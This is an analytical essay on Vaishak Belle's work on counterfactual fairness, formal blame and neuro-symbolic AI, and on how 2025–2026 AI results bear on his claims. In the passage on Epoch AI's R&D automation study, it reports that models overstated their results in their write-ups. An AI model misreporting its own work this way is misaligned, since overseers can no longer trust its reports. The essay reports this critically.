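Varley and Belle use a sum-product network to adjust data before training. The algorithm that learns the network tests pairs of variables for statistical dependence. Variables in a group unconnected to sex can stay as they are. For the others, the program subtracts the average value for each sex. If women earn £26,000 on average and men £30,000, a woman's £28,000 becomes +£2,000 and a man's £28,000 becomes −£2,000. A bank can then train any ordinary classifier on the adjusted data. The procedure can miss cases where two variables each look independent of sex but reveal it in combination.

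Varley and Belle tested the adjustment on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 people in which women are 27% more likely than men to have a bad credit rating. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, was 74.6% accurate on the original data with sex left out and 74.0% accurate on the adjusted data. In the final test, on 200 people held back for it, logistic regression was 73% accurate and predicted a bad rating for women 1.9 percentage points more often than for men. Only about 67 of those people were women, so changing the prediction for one woman would move the gap by about 1.5 points. On the validation data, a more flexible classifier left a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 for logistic regression. They suggest the flexible classifier recovered some information about sex from combinations of variables.

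These figures measure a gap between groups, not counterfactual fairness. Varley and Belle found no clear way to say how a category such as region of residence would have differed if the applicant had been a man. The credit ratings may also reflect the prejudices of the people who assigned them.

Subtracting an average applies the same correction to everyone in a group, which can fail at the extremes. If the lower-paid group also has more widely spread salaries, the correction is too small for its poorest members. Varley and Belle therefore propose percentile equivalence, which finds each person's percentile within their group and replaces their value with the one at that percentile of the whole population. A woman who earns more than 90% of women is assigned the salary that exceeds 90% of all salaries.

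They tested this on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. It underestimated the grades of black and Hispanic students at the bottom of their group's range by about a fifth less than subtracting averages did, with almost the same overall error. Average predictions for the two racial groups differed by less than 0.001, but this is weak evidence of success, because the adjustment gives both groups nearly the same average inputs, and a linear model like the one used then produces nearly the same average predictions.

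Percentile equivalence assumes that differences between groups are injustices that the model should correct. This is plausible for differences in pay, but not for every difference. Varley and Belle note that women make up less than 10% of UK prisoners. A model required to predict equal crime rates for both sexes would penalise women unfairly.

### Writing fairness as a logical constraint

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (2025), by Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues including Belle, makes counterfactual fairness part of a neural network's training. The method uses logic tensor networks, a framework that gives every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and trains the network to make the formulas as true as possible. Some formulas require accurate predictions, and another requires the decision about each person to match the decision about that person's counterfactual.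 To generate the counterfactuals, the researchers used published diagrams of which facts influence which, and trained a separate model to estimate the effects.

Heilmann and colleagues reported fuller results in a journal version in March 2026. The table covers Adult, a data set for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, and COMPAS. The protected attribute was sex for Adult and race for COMPAS. Counterfactual error is the average squared difference between the predictions for a person and for that person's counterfactual, so lower is better.

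| Data set | Training | Accuracy (%) | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy formulas only | 78.2 | 0.160 |
| Adult | With fairness constraint | 75.8 | 0.065 |
| Adult | With a constraint for each subgroup | 81.2 | 0.055 |
| Adult | Ordinary network, counterfactuals added to its data | 82.5 | 0.074 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy formulas only | 67.1 | 0.156 |
| COMPAS | With fairness constraint | 67.5 | 0.047 |
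| COMPAS | With a constraint for each subgroup | 65.1 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary network, counterfactuals added to its data | 66.1 | 0.072 |

The constraint cut the error by more than half on both data sets. On Adult, it made treatment less fair for women in the "other" ethnic group, but separate constraints for each combination of sex and race mostly prevented this. The same model produced the counterfactuals for both training and testing, so if its causal diagram is wrong, a network can score well and still treat people unfairly.

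The constraint also does not provide the kind of guarantee that MultiplexNet does. The framework computes "u implies v" as 1 − u + uv and multiplies truth values for "and". If it treats matching decisions as two implications joined by "and", equal approval scores of 0.5 for Maya and her counterfactual give a truth value of 0.56, while unequal scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.60. The formula therefore rewards confidence as well as equal treatment. The measured error still fell, so this did not defeat the constraint's purpose here.

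Heilmann and colleagues also looked for counterfactual explanations that recommend changing something a person cannot change. On COMPAS, the explanations recommended changing age more often for black defendants, so they added a constraint to make age irrelevant to negative decisions about this group. The imbalance in age almost disappeared, but imbalances in other features grew, especially in the number of previous offences. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 64.5%.

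All this work depends on computing counterfactuals, or what would have happened under a different cause. *DeepSWIP* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) does this for programs that combine neural networks with probabilistic rules. Standard inference in such programs captures only associations, so *DeepSWIP* gives interventions a causal meaning and computes counterfactuals from weighted model counts.

### Calculating blame

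Fairness concerns how a decision treats people, while blame concerns the agent who made it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness by comparing an action with its alternatives. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, the first step measures how much more likely a makes the outcome:

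δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

The second reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost more:

db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is larger than the cost of any available action. The overall blameworthiness of a is the highest value over all the alternatives.

In one of their examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but he deserves little blame because the sacrifice would have been so great. In another, five people will die whatever anyone does, and a sixth will die unless someone pulls a lever, which reduces that person's chance of death to 0.2. Someone who fails to pull it bears some blame for the sixth death but none for the other five.

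Suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy square, with a 0.30 chance of hurting someone. Going round would have lowered that chance by 0.20, to 0.10, but cost 2 more. If N is 10, the robot's blameworthiness is 0.20 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.16. If crossing costs nothing, N can be any number above 2.

| N | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
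| 100 | 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196 |

The same action is nearly five times as blameworthy at the bottom of the table as at the top. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reduction for cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. A delivery company would benefit from a low N and a high estimate of the detour's cost, while an injured pedestrian would want the reverse, so neither should decide these numbers. A regulator or court could set both, preferably before any accident, but data about robots will not show which values are right.

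### Learning blame from data

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blame takes the probabilities and costs as given. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, try to learn them. In one experiment, the logical rules in their tractable model reduced more than eight million possible situations to 180. This reduction matters because, although each probability is quick to compute, the time needed to calculate blame still grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

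The system has to separate what an action causes from what merely accompanies it. For example, surgeons may lose more patients than other doctors because they treat sicker people. Hammond and Belle compare actions within the same circumstances and then average over the circumstances, which works only if the data include everything that influenced the choice. If no one supplies the costs, the system infers them from behaviour by assuming that people choose each option with a probability proportional to how much they value its expected result.

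One of three experiments used 100,000 artificial records of lung cancer decisions, generated from a published medical strategy. The model recovered the strategy well. When a patient died during diagnosis, it assigned no blame for withholding a risky diagnostic procedure, since the procedure would only have raised the risk.

The next experiment used data from more than 1,000 people who played a game about allocating tasks to workers, and measured value by their reported happiness. Players were no more likely to choose the strategies that made them happier, contrary to the assumption behind the learned costs. Hammond and Belle suggest that the players may not have known which strategies worked or may have reported them inaccurately. Both explanations are possible, but either one would also make the learned costs unreliable.

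The last experiment was a small survey about a runaway trolley. Participants could do nothing, divert the trolley with a switch, push whoever was on the side track into its path, or sacrifice themselves. The people at risk ranged from one stranger to the participant's own family. In all 30 scenarios, the model's most likely choice matched the majority's.

The blame scores moved in sensible directions. When the chance that the family was on the side track rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for killing them by flipping the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554, and the blame for letting 100 strangers die by doing nothing fell from 0.153 to 0.110. But both scores for flipping the switch are too high. The switch worked only 60% of the time, so the probability that flipping it would kill the family was at most 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second, and blame cannot exceed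 that probability. The model had only 360 data points, about 12 per scenario, and the probabilities it learned were probably inaccurate.

A deeper weakness is that survey respondents said what they would do, not whom they would blame. Hammond and Belle acknowledge that a proper test might need an extensive survey of opinion. Their results show that a program can learn the components of the definition, but not that its scores match human judgements of blame.

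### Whose preferences a machine should learn

Costs learned from a survey may also be unsuitable for a machine. A person may reasonably save her family before a hundred strangers, but a city's driverless buses should not give her family that priority. Combining many people's answers does not solve this problem. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines a proposal to average people's preferences about dilemmas for driverless cars, including how averaging treats a minority and whether people could gain by misreporting their views. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining different people's views. A poll does the latter, and a large majority can still support a bad moral argument.

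Learned preferences may also be unstable. In the position paper *Exploring Verification Frameworks for Social Choice Alignment*, Ciupa, Belle and Komendantskaya (2025) propose checking for this with formal verification. They apply robustness checking, which tests whether a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one, to neural networks that sort people's moral preferences into clusters. In their initial results, small changes to the inputs exposed weaknesses in morally critical scenarios, and they suggest alternating between verification and further training. Such checks can reveal that a car's choice between two pedestrians depends on a trivial change in the image, but a car that reliably makes the wrong choice would pass them.

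### From a blame score to an accountable person

A critic could accept every calculation so far and still object that some harms can't be quantified. For example, a lender might pass a fairness test while demanding intrusive personal data from poor applicants, and its model would not account for their humiliation. Belle concedes much of this in his 2022 paper, writing that data collection itself can amplify abuses of power, that researchers disagree about whether formal definitions suit such questions, and that abstract models may miss cultural and political context. He does not present his approach as a solution to these problems.

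This concession means that formal measures are better at finding faults than at certifying that a system is ethical. If Maya's lender fails a test of counterfactual fairness, and the causal model is sound, that is a strong reason to investigate. She may still have a legitimate complaint even if the lender passes.

Blame scores are also limited because they depend on what the agent believed before it acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that those beliefs must be reasonable, but the formula does not check this. If poor training leaves a driverless car certain that no pedestrian is ahead, its calculated blame for hitting one is zero, but the company that trained and tested it is still accountable. Whoever is accountable has to explain what happened, compensate the victim and face a penalty if necessary, and a car can do none of these. Investigators could use a blame score to compare the actions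 open to the car, but they would also have to examine the choices of its designers, its owner and whoever approved it. Belle acknowledges that the work on blame does not deal with the roles of several actors. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, an article for the Bayes Centre, he writes that deciding whom to hold accountable "cannot rest on technological solutions alone".

### Belle on the social effects of generative AI

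Belle's public writing deals with harms that are already visible. In *The reality of Generative AI*, the companion article, he warns that deepfakes are eroding the social fabric as people find it harder to tell real images and videos from fake ones. He notes that companies, including Meta, have trained models on copyrighted books without permission, which has led to lawsuits. He also criticises employers who cut staff on the promise of AI agents.

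Belle considers the energy used to train a single language model small compared with that used by an industry such as steel, but says that the energy used to answer millions of queries adds up. He worries more about image and especially video generation, because they use far more energy for output that he thinks is arguably less useful. He leaves open whether consumer uses such as marketing and social media posts justify their environmental impact. His published concerns are about harms like these rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

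He calls for serious discussion of regulation and its effect on the workforce, but he proposes no specific rules in the articles. He advises using generative AI where high reliability is not critical and a person can oversee the results. He also warns that as work shifts towards checking AI output, the next generation loses chances to learn basic problem-solving. He gives no figures for this, but if he is right, the oversight he recommends will become less reliable, because a junior programmer who has never written and debugged code will struggle to find a subtle bug in AI-generated code.

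## Belle's argument that larger language models are not enough

Belle wants people to oversee generative AI partly because he doubts that bigger models will become reliable enough to work unsupervised. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the claim that "scaling is all you need". Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, parameters and computing power. Many researchers shared their doubts in a survey by a leading association of AI researchers, described in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. The vast majority of the association's members said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would also be needed.

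### The argument and its weakest step

Belle and Marcus do not number their premises, but their case amounts to this:

1. A language model learns correlations in text and builds no explicit world model, an internal representation of objects, their relations and how they change.
2. Reliable reasoning requires manipulating symbols according to rules.
3. Scaling does not give a language model this ability.
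4. A reliable system therefore needs a reasoning component separate from the language model.

Belle and Marcus treat the ability to substitute new names into an inference as a hallmark of logical reasoning. Someone who can infer that Ann is taller than Carl, because Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Carl, should be able to make the same inference about three strangers. Belle and Marcus think it is plausible that language models do well on tasks from their training but struggle with slight variations, so they call a separate solver "unavoidable". Elsewhere they write, more cautiously, that neuro-symbolic AI is "likely necessary" but not sufficient. In Future Medicine's *Deep Learning Is Reaching Its Limits. Here's What's Coming* (2025), Belle says that neuro-symbolic AI may not be the only solution, because it still relies on neural networks.

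The weakest step is the third, that scaling does not give a language model this ability. Even if reasoning requires following rules, a network might learn to follow them. Sejnowski, whom Belle quotes in his position paper on logic, argues that humans are a proof of principle, since they learn to reason logically through years of practice, using brains that did not evolve for it. Belle replies that artificial networks resemble brains only loosely and that evolution may have given brains a structure that networks lack. He also repeats a popular analogy, that engineers who understood aerodynamics could build aeroplanes without feathers. These are good reasons to study reasoning through logic, but they do not show that a network cannot learn to reason. The paper with Marcus does not show this either, and mostly refers readers to Marcus's earlier writing for the case against scaling.

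Belle's public statements make stronger claims than the cautious ones in the paper, and they are easier to test. In his first Bayes Centre article, he writes that "generating genuinely novel insights is arguably impossible" for language models, because everything they produce comes from manipulating correlations in language. He told Future Medicine that chatbots look as if they are thinking but are "still really relying on retrieval". He said a model might produce something excellent by chance, as a monkey at a typewriter might eventually produce a Shakespeare play.

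### World models and the car wash puzzle

Belle uses a car wash puzzle to illustrate language models' lack of a world model. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and must decide whether to drive or walk. He reports that most modern language models suggest walking, although the car has to be there. In his view, the models follow a pattern in text, where people usually walk short distances, without representing the car or the purpose of the trip. By contrast, he says, a person whose headphones stop working for the first time checks the Bluetooth settings because she knows how headphones and phones connect.

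Cambridge Spark's *Why Scaling Won't Fix What's Actually Wrong With AI* (2026), a summary of a podcast with Belle, reports that he calls such errors confabulation. He avoids "hallucination" because it suggests that the model is imagining another world. A confabulating model produces a plausible statement that happens to be wrong and is unaware of the error. The distinction matters to his argument because, if true and false statements come from the same process, an outside check looks like a better remedy than more training data.

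The puzzle is weak evidence. People who know that Noah built the ark often answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. They know the relevant fact but fail to use it, and a language model could do the same. A correct answer would not prove much either, since the puzzle has spread widely online and newer models may have trained on the solution.

Experiments on small networks are more informative. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. The network had built a simple world model from correlations alone.

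Such models can also be badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on New York taxi routes. The networks' directions were almost always valid, but the map they implied included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

Belle is right that language models contain no explicit world model, meaning a list of objects and relations that a person can read. But the Othello network shows that a world model can be useful without being explicit. The taxi experiment supports the narrower claim that a network can learn a faulty world model which works until conditions change. That is enough to justify outside checks in risky uses, but it doesn't show whether better training would fix the faults.

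### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

Belle and Marcus cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that language models cannot reason reliably. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simulator checked every move, and the models could not run code.

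On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of reasoning, although the length limit allowed longer ones. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. This last result is the best evidence for Belle's view, because symbolic programs are good at following a stated procedure exactly.

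Lawsen (2025) wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, partly as a joke, but it identified real problems with the study. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the study marked models wrong for not solving them. The longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models solved versions with 15 disks.

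The lack of space doesn't explain every failure. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models were already failing at ten disks, although the 1,023 moves would have fitted. But a model that can reason could still collapse suddenly. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes 1,023 moves without a mistake about 36% of the time. With 15 disks and 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed. A person working without paper would probably fail much sooner. The study therefore shows that the models of early 2025 were poor at long, exact calculations, which is a good reason to give them a computer. Since they could write a program that solved the puzzle, the study doesn't show that they could not understand it.

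### Mathematics without a solver

A month after the Apple study, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which used symbolic software to search for proofs. The 2025 models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the competition's time limit. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access, so its result is the clearer test of what a language model can do alone.

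The result contradicts the claim that this kind of reasoning needs a separate solver. The model had certainly seen similar problems, but these were new, so it could not have retrieved the solutions. It failed one of the six, which is an excellent result for a competitor but would be an unacceptable failure rate in software that checks aircraft controls. Belle and Marcus could still argue that *reliable* reasoning requires a solver. However, that claim is about how often errors occur, and the acceptable error rate depends on the task.

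Belle and Marcus discuss AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry at length as successes for neuro-symbolic AI, but their March 2026 paper does not mention the 2025 medals. This is a serious omission because their best example came from the same competition, where a language model did better a year later without the symbolic part.

### What happened to the limits of scaling

In his second Bayes Centre article, Belle describes a plausible future in which language models handle routine writing but their capabilities plateau without advancing toward "genuine reasoning or creativity". Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, do not fit this scenario. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored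 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Retrieval probably does not explain most of this rise, because the test is meant to make remembered answers useless. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but applying that training to a new environment is the kind of generalisation that Belle and Marcus doubt.

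Scaling may not be the only cause of the rise. Companies now combine larger models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. They also change the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the surrounding software accounted for about 30 points. Belle could therefore be right that predicting more text with a larger network would not have been enough. But few companies still rely on that alone, so even if he is right, we could conclude little from that about the systems people use.

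### Whether AI can produce anything new

The claim about novelty has held up least well. Over four months in 2026, AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and fully formalized the results in the proof-checking language Lean.

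In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected count. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

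In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), the mathematician Kim Morrison explains that one of OpenAI's two routes to the result follows a programme Morrison helped develop. The Lean proof uses the other route.

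No mathematician had obtained these results before, so Belle's claim is false if "novel" means previously unknown. He could reply that the proofs recombine existing ideas. This is partly true, since OpenAI used Morrison's programme and the Riemann proof draws on decades of number theory. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so a standard of novelty that excludes these proofs would also exclude most human proofs.

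The typewriter comparison fails too. A proof checker can reject a wrong proof, but it cannot make random guessing likely to find a correct one. Even with only two options at each of 1,000 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 302 digits. A system that finds a correct proof of that length must be choosing its steps well. Belle accepts this about AlphaProof, writing that it does not find solutions by chance and that its neural part guides the search.

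Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but gives much of the credit to Alpöge, who guided Claude for months, and to Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which both relied on. Marcus doubts that the method will work in fields such as biology or business, where nothing can check an answer so decisively. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which did not generalise to much else. He adds that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and that he has heard of no new techniques in it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, corrects the page count, reporting that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

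Marcus is right about Alpöge's contribution, but human guidance cannot explain the other results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, includes the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some of the proofs in the catalogue have no Lean version, so it is harder to credit Lean for all of them.

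Marcus's doubt about other fields has better support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, which is close to what Belle means by confabulation. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

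This evidence is also a problem for Belle's remedy. The models could run experiments and measure the outcomes, so they already had a way to compute exactly, but they lacked a good enough idea, and a logic solver would not have supplied one.

### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Belle's reply to much of this evidence is that the successful systems are already neuro-symbolic. Cambridge Spark reports his example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The language model interprets the request and writes a script or an algebraic expression, and a conventional program carries out the precise computation. ToM-LM, which passes puzzles about belief to a solver, has the same design. On this view, the Riemann proof is a success for neuro-symbolic AI, because Lean is a symbolic system.

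The reply is fair where the symbolic part is essential. Without Lean, nobody could have confirmed an unreadable proof in a day. The reply is less convincing when applied to every model that can run code. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus ask whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver (a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true), and they leave the question open.

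Suppose a host wants to seat twelve guests in a row with no two rivals side by side. Given these conditions, a SAT solver either finds a seating or proves that none exists. A language model might instead write a Python script that tries a million random seatings out of 479 million and, if none works, reports that no seating exists. That conclusion could be false even if the interpreter runs the script perfectly, because the interpreter guarantees only that the computer does what the script specifies. The language model still did the reasoning behind the script.

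Belle and Marcus use the term even more broadly when they describe AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as very much in the spirit of neuro-symbolic modelling because its design includes geometric constraints. Future Medicine presents AlphaFold as a leading achievement of deep learning. In the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Marcus says neuro-symbolic AI covers "a very large universe".

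With a definition this broad, almost no result could count against the thesis. Nearly every leading AI product can now run code, so any success counts in its favour, and any failure can be blamed on poor integration. As a result, the thesis no longer predicts much. In 2020, the claim that language models would need symbolic tools was a substantial forecast, and it has largely come true. Today it describes what companies already do and gives them no reason to change course.

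A narrow definition, on which the system must pass its reasoning to a separate logic engine, makes a testable prediction, and the olympiad result counts against it. Belle could defend an intermediate position, that symbolic checking matters most during training. Belle and Marcus complain that developers do not always acknowledge the role of symbolic tools, and a model that solves problems unaided may have been trained on problems that software could mark. This is plausible, but it differs from the claim that the finished system needs a solver.

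The most useful prediction in Belle's and Marcus's work is that AI will progress fastest where its answers can be checked. Cambridge Spark reports Belle's argument that AI-generated code has improved much more than AI-generated prose because code, unlike most prose, can be clearly tested. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The results from 2026 fit both claims, since models proved famous theorems but struggled to invent a training method. But Epoch's training-method task also had a measurable outcome, so a machine's ability to check the answer doesn't fully explain the difference.

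### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the whole approach is misguided. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into AI systems, and that search and learning, general methods that use more computing power, repeatedly overtake those systems. He told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

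The best answer is that symbolic does not have to mean handcrafted. The article cites Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of permitted moves. The tree contains the rules of chess but no strategy. Lean likewise checks whether a proof is valid but does not show how to find one. Both support search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

His objection is stronger against attempts to write down knowledge about the everyday world. Since 1984, the Cyc project has collected more than 25 million logical statements of common sense. Belle and Marcus suggest that ideas from it could be pivotal in making generative models trustworthy. In the Scientific American article, Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who is sympathetic to combining methods, calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Common-sense rules often have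 many exceptions, according to the article.

Handwritten structure can still help when data are scarce. Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling, built a system that recognises objects with a neural network and answers questions about their positions with a symbolic program. She says a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth. A hospital with 7,000 patient records would gain little from the falling cost of data and computing power, which Sutton could cite in reply.

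Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. He agrees with Belle that language models lack an adequate world model, but he wants machines to learn one from data such as video instead of connecting a language model to a logic engine. Neural networks and logic engines are technically difficult to combine because the networks learn gradually, while logic treats statements as either true or false.

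Methods such as MultiplexNet show that a network can be trained by gradient descent with some logical constraints built in. A separate solver does not need to be differentiable at all. For example, a network can propose a proof, Lean can check whether it is valid, and the result can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. LeCun's objection therefore applies to placing classical logic inside a network, but is weak against using logic as an external tool. He can still reasonably ask Belle where the symbols for a messy scene should come from if the network has not already learned to represent what is in it.
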